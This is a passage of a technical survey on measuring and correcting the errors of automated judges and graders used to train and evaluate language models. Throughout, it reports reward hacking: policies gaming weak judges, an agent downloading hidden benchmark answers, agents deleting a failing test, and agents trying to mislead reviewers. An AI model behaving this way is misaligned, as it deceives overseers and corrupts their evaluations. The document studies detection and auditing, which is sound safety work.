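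The proof fails if outside knowledge, such as the contents of the medicine's leaflet, rules out one of the paired worlds. Knowing the oracle's overall error rate usually would not rule one out, because many different sets of passed outputs could account for the same number of errors.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues made an older version of this argument in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). They pair each world with one in which every true reward r, on a scale from 0 to 1, becomes 1 − r, while the observed rewards stay the same. An agent that does well in one world does badly in the other. Their example is a robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward. Without other information, the robot cannot tell whether the reward for showering or the reward for baking cakes is the false one.

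Everitt and colleagues call their result unsurprising because they allow every possible corruption of the reward. Moya, Thornley and Lin's version is harder to dismiss because it holds even when every rejection is correct. Everitt and colleagues also show that limiting the number of corrupted states may not protect an agent that tries to correct for them. Richer data about the true reward can sometimes solve the problem completely.

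### Why people still catch exploitation

People do catch exploitation, often by reading these same records. For example, Huang and colleagues' policy learned to answer mathematics problems with a single brace, and anyone who looked at its outputs could tell something was wrong.

This is consistent with the theorem, which rules out only a guarantee that holds in every possible world. People reading the log already know that a brace doesn't solve an equation, so they can exclude the worlds where it does. Even a sudden jump in reward, like the one in that experiment, is suspicious only to someone who expects real progress to be gradual, because the record would look the same if the policy had really improved that quickly.

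Two runs can earn the same verdict for very different work. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark task in which an agent must work out which telecom records belong together. One agent built a program to match the records. Another found the task's public repository, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them to the required format. Both got full marks. A correct answer file doesn't show how the agent produced it, but evidence of the download is enough to tell the two runs apart.

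Zheng and colleagues used human-labelled runs to test how much such evidence helps. A detector given only the transcripts was 36% accurate at separating runs that used a shortcut from runs that could have but didn't. Accuracy was 96% with evidence from the surrounding infrastructure, such as how the system assembled the scorer's input. These were benchmark runs with no training, but a training loop could collect the same kind of evidence.

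Every real monitor starts with some knowledge, so the theorem's practical use is to prompt us to ask what a monitor knows beyond the verdicts. The answer also suggests which failures the monitor will miss.

### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues proposed a warning signal in May 2026 that needs no judge once training is under way. It applies to their rubric experiments, in which the policy doesn't have the rubric during training. To take the measurement, the researchers put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample ten answers to each of 300 questions, and calculate how probable the policy would find those answers without the rubric. The self-internalization gap is

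$$\Delta = \text{average of }\left[\ell(y \mid x) - \ell(y \mid x, C)\right]$$

where x is the question, C is the rubric, y is an answer written with the rubric, and ℓ is the average log-probability per token. If ℓ is −0.8 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, the gap is −0.3, so a typical token is about 26% less probable without the rubric. A gap closer to zero means that the policy has come to answer more as it would if it had the criteria in front of it.

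In all four main training runs, the gap's correlation with the score from the panel of three stronger models was between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap came closest to zero partway through training and then levelled off or widened again, while the judge's own reward kept rising until about the end. The gap was always closest to zero within 100 steps of the highest panel score. In a comparison of medical policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, stopping when the gap was closest to zero lost at most 0.13% of the best panel score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the highest training reward.

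The gap is useful because the rubric's text contains information about quality that the weak judge's verdicts lose. It also relies on the policy being better at following the criteria than the judge is at grading them. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this with the panel. Given the rubric, even the untrained model scored 0.75 on medical questions, higher than any policy trained against the weak judge scored without the rubric. A developer without a panel would have to assume this.

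The signal therefore cannot reveal faults in the rubric. When the strong judge supplied the reward for medical questions, the gap kept improving until the end of training, but the panel, judging without the rubric, preferred the original model's answers. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so the correlations may be less consistent in other runs.

### An agent that reads training logs

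In June 2026, Wang, Hao and colleagues tested whether a language-model agent could find the start of exploitation in a training log. They used the runs with planted judge biases described earlier, from their testbed CHERRL, because they could date the exploitation in those runs. They counted exploitation as having started once the bonus for the planted feature had begun to inflate the average reward and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

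The Reward Hacking Detection Agent receives the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but neither the unmodified score nor any description of the bias. It compares early answers with late ones, identifies a feature the policy may be exploiting, writes code to count it, and searches the steps in between for the point where it began to spread. In one run, it found that medical answers increasingly ended with phrases like "feel free to ask".

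| Detector | Runs with exploitation found | Total distance from the reference start, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Detection agent with Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 120 |
| General coding agent with Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 198 |
| General coding agent with Claude models | 6 of 6 | 269–420 |
| Monitor that reads sampled steps separately | 3 of 6 | 217 on the three it found |

The specialised agent's estimate of when exploitation began was off by an average of 20 steps. Most of the error came from one run in which exploitation grew so gradually that any starting point is somewhat arbitrary. The simple monitor read each answer and its reasoning but never compared steps, and giving it the scores did not help. An answer that ends with "feel free to ask" looks ordinary on its own, so a monitor has to compare answers across steps to detect the exploitation.

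The log shows that a phrase became more common and that answers containing it scored well. If users wanted every answer to end with that phrase, the same log would record an improvement. The judgement that the phrase is worthless therefore comes from what the language model learned elsewhere about good answers, and from tools that its designers built to look for known kinds of exploitation.

These results are promising but cover easy cases. All six runs contained exploitation. Wang and colleagues report no results for the two runs in which the policy did not exploit the planted bias, so the agent's false-alarm rate is unknown. They also acknowledge that their shortcuts mostly left visible traces in wording or layout. If a judge passed subtly wrong medical advice, there would be no such trace, and an agent built on a similar model might also accept the advice.

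The agent's explanation can be wrong even when its timing is right. A version using a larger open model placed the start of one self-praise exploit within a single step, but attributed it to a formatting template. A loop that acted on this explanation would have repaired the template instead of the actual cause.

### Projected audit correction

Audit labels supply the missing information directly. Moya, Thornley and Lin propose using labels on passed outputs to correct training updates as they happen. The simplest correction changes the weights to make the missed failures that the audit found less likely. This can also make good outputs less likely, because they depend on the same weights.

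Their solution is to remove the part of the correction that would change the pass rate. Every passed output is either good or a missed failure, so if the pass rate is unaffected, any probability that the missed failures lose must go to good outputs. Let g be the gradient of the pass rate, meaning the direction in weight space that raises it fastest, and let m be the gradient of the probability of a missed failure. Training then follows

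$$\dot\theta = g - \lambda\, m_\perp, \qquad m_\perp = m - \frac{g\cdot m}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g$$

where θ stands for the weights and λ sets the strength of the correction. Subtracting the multiple of g is the projection.

Suppose the model has only two weights, with g = (1, 0) and m = (0.6, 0.3). Per unit of strength, the simple correction lowers missed failures at a rate of 0.45 and good outputs at a rate of 0.15. The projected correction, m⊥ = (0, 0.3), raises good outputs at a rate of 0.09, but it lowers missed failures at a rate of only 0.09, one fifth of the rate under the simple correction.

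Theorem 5.1 states when this is enough. At any given moment, the pass rate rises as fast as it would without the correction. Missed failures become less likely, and good outputs more likely, whenever

$$\lambda\,\lVert m_\perp\rVert^2 > g\cdot m$$

The right-hand side is the rate at which ordinary training increases missed failures. In the example it is 0.6, so λ must be greater than about 6.7.

If the correction stays strong enough throughout training, the theorem also limits h, the share of missed failures among passed outputs:

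$$h(t) \le e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\,h(0) + \frac{D}{4\lambda\kappa}\left(1-e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\right)$$

Here κ is a guaranteed minimum effect of the correction, and D is the greatest pressure the oracle's reward puts on the policy to favour missed failures over good outputs. If λκ is 2 and D is 0.4, the limit approaches 5% whatever the starting share.

The theorem assumes full coverage, meaning that the audit labels include every missed failure the policy has any chance of producing during the period. No developer could meet this condition for open-ended text. Moya, Thornley and Lin show that partial coverage can work if the direction calculated from the audited failures still reduces missed failures as a whole. Auditing passed outputs at random and weighting each failure found by the inverse of its chance of selection gives the right direction on average, but with few audits a single update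 can point the wrong way. Outputs that have no chance of selection get no protection, and consistent mistakes by the auditors would carry over into the correction.

### The digit-replacement test

Moya, Thornley and Lin tried the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. In the task, described earlier, the model replaces six digits with pairs of digits and the oracle checks only the last pair. Each prompt also contained a "hint" with the right last pair and at least one mistake before it, so copying the hint always produced a missed failure. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and answers that the oracle rejects. They then trained it with reinforcement learning for 20 rounds, with 320 outputs in total, and repeated each condition five times.

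| Training | Passed outputs audited | Pass rate | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| Ordinary GRPO | None | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| Projected correction | All | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction | Half | 99.1% | 93.9% |
| Projected correction | A quarter | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| Correction without projection | All | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| Correction without projection | Half | 99.1% | 97.2% |
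| Correction without projection | A quarter | 99.5% | 96.1% |

The pass rate ended near 99% in every trained condition, so the oracle's verdicts would not distinguish the model that was almost always right from the one that was almost always wrong. The difference between them came more from the audit labels than from the projection, since the simple correction ended slightly higher at every auditing rate. The projection did help early on. After five rounds of full auditing, the model answered 85.0% of a separate set of prompts correctly with the projection and 65.6% without it.

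Full auditing gives the loop a trusted label for every output that matters, so it hardly needs its original oracle. The result from auditing a quarter of passed outputs is more interesting because it took only 72 labels on average, instead of about 293. The researchers did not compare either correction with the simplest use of those labels, which is to give the audited failures no reward.

The task is also close to ideal for auditing. A program can look up the right answer, so it can label outputs without human effort and the labels are always correct. The main exploit is copying the hint, which the researchers taught the model to do in advance, and a label on one copied hint helps to correct the others. A safety judge, however, may miss many unrelated kinds of failure, and a label on one kind might not help correct the others.

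Auditing a quarter of passed outputs would take a great deal of expert time in a larger loop. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs generated about a million answers each. If half the answers in such a run passed an oracle and an expert spent five minutes on each audit, checking a quarter of them would take more than 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. Wang and colleagues consider dense human feedback throughout training infeasible. A much lower rate might be enough in a large loop, because the accuracy of the correction depends more on the number of failures found than on the share of outputs audited, but Moya, Thornley and Lin did not test rates below a quarter.

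## How to audit a failure oracle

An audit measures an oracle's errors by comparing its verdicts with those of a more trusted source, on outputs like those it will judge. The trusted source can be an expert, a group of reviewers or, where one exists, an exact computation. A single audit goes out of date because the loop keeps changing the outputs, so developers need one audit before the loop starts, a smaller one in every round, and a separate check before they report results.

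### Before the loop starts

The first audit needs both real failures and acceptable outputs, because a developer can measure sensitivity only on failures and specificity only on acceptable outputs. The test of the Self-Improving Safety Framework in *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (Slater, 2025) has a gap. GPT-4o judged conversations with Mistral-7B, a base model without safety training, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote a new blocking rule whenever the judge reported a breach. Across 520 harmful prompts, the loop added 234 rules and blocked 283 of the prompts.

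Slater first tested the judge on 200 cases in which the right verdict was always "breach". It got all 200 right, but so would a judge that always returns "breach". Slater later sent 520 ordinary requests through the system, which blocked none of them. That rules out a judge that always returns "breach", but ordinary requests are easy to judge correctly. Neither test included harmful requests that received a harmless answer, such as a refusal or, from a base model, irrelevant text.

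The main results suggest that those cases matter. The 283 blocked prompts and the 237 reported breaches add up to exactly 520, so the judge apparently called every unblocked attack a breach. Perhaps every answer really was harmful, but a judge that reacted to the prompt and ignored the answer would have produced the same count. (Slater's cost section counts 283 judge calls, which doesn't fit, so one of the figures must be wrong.)

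A better test set would include several answers to the same dangerous question, such as a refusal, a responsible explanation, confident nonsense, and instructions with one step missing. Reviewers should label them without seeing the oracle's verdicts. A hundred failures give a rough estimate of the oracle's sensitivity. If it catches 80, the 95% interval runs from about 71% to 87%. If the loop uses reinforcement learning, auditors can also measure the selection error using pairs of outputs in which one is known to be better. Published human-labelled tests of safety judges are a useful start, but their outputs come from other models and attacks.

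### Testing a programmatic oracle in advance

A developer can test a fixed grader with much less effort by generating thousands of outputs designed to break it, which software engineers call fuzzing. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) wrote a deliberately buggy version and a stricter version of each of three graders, which checked final answers in mathematics, tool calls in JSON, and short programs. A generator then altered outputs, for example by stating two contradictory answers or printing the expected text instead of returning it. Each altered output had a label recording whether it was actually correct, and both versions of the grader graded it.

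The buggy graders accepted 83% of the wrong mathematics answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs, while the strict ones accepted none. These rates are a poor guide to how graders perform in real use, because Ray planted the bugs and chose alterations that would trigger them. The stepwise repairs are more informative. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the share of wrong answers the mathematics grader accepted from 83% to 23%. Adding a check for contradictory answers changed nothing, and an exact numerical comparison then reduced the share to zero. A developer who records this rate after each repair can see which checks lower it.

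Ray also ran three open-source checkers on some of the cases. The first, math-verify, accepted all ten answers that contained the right value but did not mark it as the final answer. Whether that is an error depends on what the task requires. A checker built on the SymPy algebra library rejected those ten and still accepted all 40 correct answers, although it failed to parse more of the inputs. The third, jsonschema, rejected all 80 bad tool calls because it could not parse any of them. Its rules were never applied, so the result is no evidence that they are sound. A fuzzing report should therefore count unreadable outputs separately from rejected ones.

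Every case on which two graders disagree is worth reviewing by hand, even if nobody has labelled it. But comparing graders does not reveal a bug they share, because both give the same wrong verdict.

A static audit uses the model's own mistakes instead of invented ones. In the weak-test experiment described earlier, Chuyifei Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and ran them against both the original tests and the much larger replacement set. Each task's leakiness score was the fraction that failed the larger set, out of those that passed the original tests. This score had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded programs on each task that failed the larger set during training. On tasks that the audit marked as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the larger set, compared with 2.1% on the others. The correlations for two other models were 0.81 and 0.70.

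The audit found the bad rewards but did not predict harm, since the two training runs scored almost the same on held-out tasks. It is also weak on hard tasks, where few of the 16 programs pass. If four programs pass and none is wrong, the true leakiness could still be as high as 60%.

Neither method accounts for a model that is trying to cheat. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports the results of asking three frontier models to cheat on 1,860 terminal tasks without access to the checking code. A model judge, with people auditing its verdicts, confirmed successful cheats on 22% of the tasks. In Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, the figure was 47 of 89 tasks. This rate depends on the attacker, as Rajan's two rates for the same tests showed, so it should be reported with the attacker's name and considered out of date when a stronger model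 appears.

### In every round

Once the loop is running, the audit should use fresh outputs from the current model, and reviewers should label some that the oracle flagged and some that it passed. Audits often check only one of these groups. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) describes an audit of five computer-use benchmarks in which 15.3% of 150 sampled "fail" verdicts were wrong. That audit did not check any passes, so it measured false alarms but could not find missed failures.

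The developer already has q, the share of all outputs that the oracle flagged. A random sample of flagged outputs gives F, the share of them that are real failures, and a random sample of passed outputs gives M, the share of those that are. The true failure rate is then

$$p = qF + (1-q)M$$

and the oracle's sensitivity is qF/p. Statisticians call this stratified sampling. It divides the outputs into groups, samples each group separately, and weights each result by the group's share of the whole, so reviewers can examine a rare group closely without distorting the total.

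Suppose an oracle flags 500 of 10,000 outputs. Reviewers label 200 of the flagged outputs and find 84 real failures (42%), then label 600 of the passed outputs and find three (0.5%). The estimated overall failure rate is 2.6%, and the estimated sensitivity is about 82%. Because reviewers found only three failures among the passed outputs, the true rate in that group could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 1.5%. At the upper end, the sensitivity would be only about 60%.

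Reviewers will often find no missed failures. If a share x of the passed outputs are failures, a random sample of n passed outputs contains none of them with probability (1 − x)ⁿ. That probability falls to 5% when x is about 3/n, which is known as the "rule of three". So if reviewers find no failures in a random sample of 300 passed outputs, they can conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of all passed outputs are failures. Labeling that sample takes 25 hours at five minutes per output.

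An upper bound of 1% on the rate of missed failures can still leave the oracle's sensitivity very uncertain. If the oracle flags 0.5% of outputs and every flag is correct, missed failures could outnumber detected ones by two to one, and the sensitivity could be as low as a third.

Even so, small audits can expose large blind spots. After the five rounds of repair in the earlier example, about 4% of the outputs the oracle passed were failures, so a random sample of 75 of them would have had a 95% chance of containing at least one failure.

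Developers can divide the passed outputs further, by attack, topic or style, and sample more heavily where they suspect a blind spot, but they should still sample every group. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a limited number of trusted labels where each has the most effect on training. Labels chosen that way cannot replace a random sample for estimating a rate.

### Correcting a measured rate

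If a developer knows the oracle's sensitivity s and specificity c, the flagged rate alone is enough to recover the true failure rate. The first section gave the flagged rate as q = sp + (1 − c)(1 − p). Collecting the terms in p gives q = (s + c − 1)p + (1 − c), and therefore

$$p = \frac{q + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

If an oracle flags 5% of outputs and has a specificity of 97%, the true failure rate depends on its sensitivity. If its sensitivity is 80%, the true rate is 0.02/0.77, or 2.6%. If its sensitivity has fallen to 11%, as in the last round of the earlier example, the true rate is 0.02/0.08, or 25%.

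| | Sensitivity 80% | Sensitivity 11% |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs flagged | 5% | 5% |
| True failure rate | 2.6% | 25% |
| Flagged outputs that are real failures | 42% | 55% |
| Passed outputs that are real failures | 0.5% | 23% |

The third row shows why auditing only the flags is dangerous. A developer who found that 55% of flags were real, up from 42%, might conclude that the oracle had improved. Auditing thirty passed outputs as well would show whether it had, because at a failure rate of 23%, a sample of that size would almost certainly contain several failures.

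Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges and add a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in s and c themselves. Apart from small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected rate is

$$\frac{1}{(s+c-1)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + \frac{p^2\,s(1-s)}{m_f} + \frac{(1-p)^2\,c(1-c)}{m_a}\right]$$

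where n is the number of outputs the oracle judged, m_f is the number of labelled failures and m_a is the number of labelled acceptable outputs. In 10,000 simulations of a judge with 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity, intervals based on the raw verdicts almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of it. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

The formula also helps plan the labelling. In the example with 80% sensitivity, suppose the oracle has judged a very large number of outputs and reviewers have labelled 100 failures and 100 acceptable outputs. The corrected rate is 2.6%, give or take 4.2 percentage points, which is too imprecise to be useful. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, because nearly all outputs are acceptable and so a small change in the false-alarm rate changes the corrected rate a lot. Labelling 1,000 acceptable outputs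 instead of 100 shrinks the margin to 1.4 points. For these numbers, the best split is about 16 acceptable outputs for every failure. Lee and colleagues suggest choosing the split by first labelling a small pilot set, with about ten of each kind.

At low failure rates, it may be better to ignore the oracle's verdicts. Lee and colleagues compare the corrected estimate with labelling the same number of random outputs and counting the failures. By their condition, if a judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 95%, the corrected estimate is more precise only when the failure rate is between about 6% and 94%. A loop with a target below 5%, such as A3, would get a more precise estimate from the labels alone. In their tests on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes between pairs of answers, none of seven judges was accurate enough to beat human labels used directly, though GPT-4.1-mini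 was on an easier benchmark.

### Old error rates and new models

Measuring s and c once and reusing them after every repair requires fewer labels, but the corrected estimate can then be further from the truth than the raw verdicts. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested the effect of sharing error rates between two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points.

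The correction made things worse because the judge was much better at grading one model than the other. Fiedler summarises a judge's quality as J = s + c − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. The correction divides by J, so an error in J has a greater effect when J is small. On mathematics questions, where J was higher and the difference between the models was within the margin of error, the shared correction still produced a confident gap of 6 to 9 points between two practically equal models.

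For this purpose, a repaired model is a different model. Fiedler did not study repair loops, but the result is a good reason to remeasure s and c in each round, especially to support a claim that the new model fails less often than the old one.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines a large number of cheap verdicts with a small number of trusted labels, without estimating s and c separately. In the simplest version, the developer takes the oracle's flagged rate on all outputs and adds the average error found in a labelled random sample. A refinement called PPI++, in the form that Fiedler gives, is

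$$\hat p = \bar y + \lambda\,(q - q_{\text{lab}})$$

where ȳ is the share of real failures in the labelled sample, q is the oracle's flagged rate on all outputs, and q_lab is its flagged rate on the labelled sample. The number λ sets how much the estimate relies on the oracle. At λ = 0 the oracle has no influence, and λ = 1 gives the simplest version.

Suppose reviewers label 400 random outputs from a collection of 10,000 and find 12 failures, or 3%. The oracle flagged 6% of the sample but only 5% of the whole collection, so the sample probably has a slightly higher failure rate than the collection. Setting λ = 1 subtracts the full one-point difference, which lowers the estimate from 3% to 2%. The best λ is about p(1 − p)J / [q(1 − q)]. For the oracle with 80% sensitivity, this is 0.41, which gives an estimate of 2.6%.

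By the same formulas, adding the oracle's verdicts is as useful as having about 46% more human labels when the oracle's sensitivity is 80%, but only about 3% more when its sensitivity is 11%. The method still works with a poor oracle because it falls back on the human labels, whereas the earlier correction divides by a number close to zero.

Lee and colleagues prefer the earlier correction because prediction-powered inference becomes biased when the labelled set has a different failure rate from the outputs under test. The correction remains valid in that case as long as s and c stay the same. This is a fair argument when a fixed judge is used on several similar datasets, but in a repair loop s and c are likely to change too, so an old labelled set could bias both methods. A random sample from the current model meets the requirement of prediction-powered inference by construction, so prediction-powered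 inference is the better default here.

PPI++ cannot correct for a very bad judge, even with separate labels for each model. On the biology questions, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 13 to 15 points when the true lead was 4.8, and most of its intervals missed the true value. Fiedler advises weakening the claim when J is low instead of looking for the most favourable estimator. The recommended report also gives the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J, the number of labels and which models they came from, and which sources of random variation the interval covers.

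### Before results are reported

Fresh labels can correct the oracle's verdicts on the loop's own prompts, but those prompts may all resemble the ones used for the repair. Before reporting a result, developers should also test the model on different prompts, using a second oracle that the loop has never optimised against.

Chen and colleagues built several such safeguards into the automated alignment researchers described earlier, in a study that Anthropic released in August 2026. The agents worked on ten kinds of failure, including sycophancy and prompt injection. Each method's score was the geometric mean of its improvements on the benchmarks the agents optimised, so a method scored zero if it left any of these benchmarks at or below its starting level. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score.

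A monitor, also powered by Claude Opus 4.8, read each method's code before it ran. It rejected methods that copied answers from a stronger model, used a larger model to generate data, or used any benchmark data. Another monitor compared the code with the agent's written description. The operating system kept the unseen benchmark in an account that the agents could not read. This is a fixed check that doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

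On the unseen benchmark, the leading method beat the original model on all ten failures. The final test used Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test for one, three or five turns. A judge then scores the worst behaviour in the transcript from 1 to 10. The repaired models did better on almost every combination of failure and conversation length.

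These tests are more independent than the agents' own score, but each has ties to it. Chen and colleagues required the unseen benchmark to involve the same mechanism as the training benchmarks. For deception, both the unseen and training benchmarks measured lying under pressure but not lying on instruction. For power seeking, the unseen test used new games from a benchmark the agents were already optimising. Success therefore shows that a repair carries over to new scenarios, but other mechanisms behind the same failure remain untested. Chen and colleagues call the unseen benchmark a validation set because they used it to choose the method for Petri.

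Petri used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both auditor and judge, so the researcher, monitor, auditor and final judge were all Claude models. They may overlook the same things, as the evidence on correlated errors suggests. The ban on copying from stronger models reduces one danger, since the repaired models could not simply learn to write like Claude. Having people label a sample of Petri transcripts would directly test how much the shared model family matters.

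In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 by optimising its Petri score, so Petri could no longer serve as a second oracle. The repaired model closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full alignment training. The comparison is still interesting, but it needs a separate test before anyone can treat the two models as nearly equally safe.

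The check on general ability had a more obvious weakness in its small sample size. It rejected a method only if the 95% interval for the new score lay entirely below the interval for the old one. On a 200-prompt test of instruction following, scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, yet every method passed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but cannot show that ability is unchanged. Anthropic adds in its summary that the accepted methods may have damaged abilities that nobody measured.

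Besides the repeated runs described earlier, ten of the 39 confirmed cases of cheating involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewer. The search for cheating also needs an audit, because the review covered only runs that a first monitor had flagged. The 2.4% rate (39 of 1,601) therefore includes only detected cheating. If a careful reading of 300 unflagged runs had found no cheating, the rule of three would have put the undetected share at no more than about 1%.

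### When the trusted labels are wrong

Labeling errors distort an audit's results. Suppose a sample of 300 outputs that the oracle passed contains no real failures. If reviewers wrongly label 2% of acceptable outputs as failures, they will report about six that the oracle appears to have missed. A second reviewer can check each apparent missed failure, but should also check some outputs that the first reviewer accepted, because otherwise corrections can only lower the measured failure rate.

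Chuyifei Zhang's study shows how unstable trusted labels can be. In a first check of 24 supposedly wrong programs, eight verdicts depended on quirks of the tests. A replacement check also failed, when evidence overturned the labels of six of 20 programs marked as definitely wrong. Zhang then classified all 2,821 of one model's programs that had been rewarded but had failed the larger test set. As the rules improved, the share counted as genuinely wrong fell from 69% to 60% and then 48%. Each new rule could only reduce the number of programs counted as wrong. That was a cautious choice for a study trying to prove that tests reward bad code, but in a safety audit the same practice would make the model look safer.

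Verdicts from model reviewers also differ. In Rajan's examination of training data for a coding agent, 169 patches behaved differently from the reference fix on a case described in the bug report. One model classified 60 as wrong, and a second, without access to the first model's verdicts, classified 88 as wrong. No person labelled any of the patches, so the difference between the two counts is a rough measure of the uncertainty about how many patches were wrong.

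When a program can answer the question, running it is safer than relying on a model's judgment. Rajan used a model to judge whether newly written tests blocked known bad patches, then ran the tests. Of the 61 "blocks" verdicts that execution could check, 30 were wrong. First discarding tests that failed on the correct patch lowered the error rate only somewhat, to 16 of 42. Only one of the seven vulnerable tasks that the model judged repaired had been repaired.

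A program can rarely check whether an output is harmful, but reviewers can at least write down their standard in advance, label some outputs twice, and report how often the labels disagree. If two experts disagree on 5% of outputs, an audit cannot support a claim that the oracle errs on only 1%.

### Rare and severe failures

Random sampling takes a lot of labeling when the failure that matters is rare. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 outputs, reviewers would have to label about 30,000. At five minutes each, one round would take 2,500 hours, and finding a single example would still give them little information about the rate.

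A second, cruder screen can focus labeling on the outputs most likely to contain severe failures. Suppose a filter for detailed technical instructions selects 1% of the outputs, and that 1% contains 90% of the severe failures. If the failure rate within the selected group is then 0.9%, labeling about 330 of those outputs gives a 95% chance of finding at least one severe failure. The other 10% of the failures are in the remaining 99% of the outputs, where the audit is very unlikely to find them. The developer also needs some evidence for the 90% figure. That evidence usually comes from known failures, and the figure may not hold for new ones.

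Deliberate attacks can also find severe failures. A successful attack proves that a failure exists, but attackers don't choose prompts at random, so the number of successes can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users would meet the failure. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures first among the ways automated repair could go wrong, because without a benchmark the agents have nothing to optimise. One of their suggestions is a tool that turns a few newly discovered examples into a realistic test.

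For severe failures, a developer may have to report a much weaker bound than they would like. If an audit of 3,000 outputs finds no catastrophic failures, it supports an upper bound of about one in 1,000 on their rate. A system with a million conversations a day could meet that bound and still have almost 1,000 catastrophic failures a day.

### Who may change the oracle

When an audit finds errors, someone has to correct the oracle, and that person can misuse the power to change it or use it carelessly. The browser-testing agents described earlier reached a 100% pass rate partly by deleting a test that kept failing. *The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) proposes a structure that separates the model from its safety oracle and divides the work of changing the oracle among several roles.

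A red team looks for failures that the oracle misses. A verification team checks each candidate against a written list of norms. A triage team groups and ranks the confirmed violations, and a refinement team prepares a correction. Each correction becomes a signed, numbered version of the oracle. The version comes with a record of the failures that prompted it and the results of regression tests, which check that earlier correct verdicts have not changed. Operators can introduce a version gradually and return to the previous one. People can keep control of the norms, thresholds and release approvals.

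The proposal also distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. An oracle may be unsure of its verdict, or it may be sure but judging a kind of case that nobody has audited. If either uncertainty is too high, the system blocks the action or refers it to a person. To catch an oracle's confident mistakes, Malomgré and Simoens put confident "safe" verdicts near the front of the verification queue. A developer would also need a random sample to estimate the oracle's error rate, because a queue ordered by suspicion cannot provide one.

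Malomgré and Simoens's demonstrations are small. In one, a simulated assistant for hospital patients handled 15 fixed cases. At first it referred nine of them to a person, and after two updates to the oracle it referred none. The updates were tested on the cases that had prompted them, so the result shows only that the system runs. They do not claim that it is safe for clinical use.

Dividing the roles doesn't make them independent. The proposal allows software agents to fill any of them, and if the same language model searched for failures, confirmed them and wrote the corrections, its blind spots would affect every stage. The simplest and probably most valuable separation is to ensure that whatever earns a reward from the oracle's verdicts can't change the oracle or choose its audit sample.

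Version numbers also matter for the reported results, because if the oracle changes between rounds, a drop in the measured failure rate could come from the new oracle instead of the repaired model. To separate the two effects, the developer can run both oracle versions on the same labelled outputs, then use a single version to judge the model before and after the repair.
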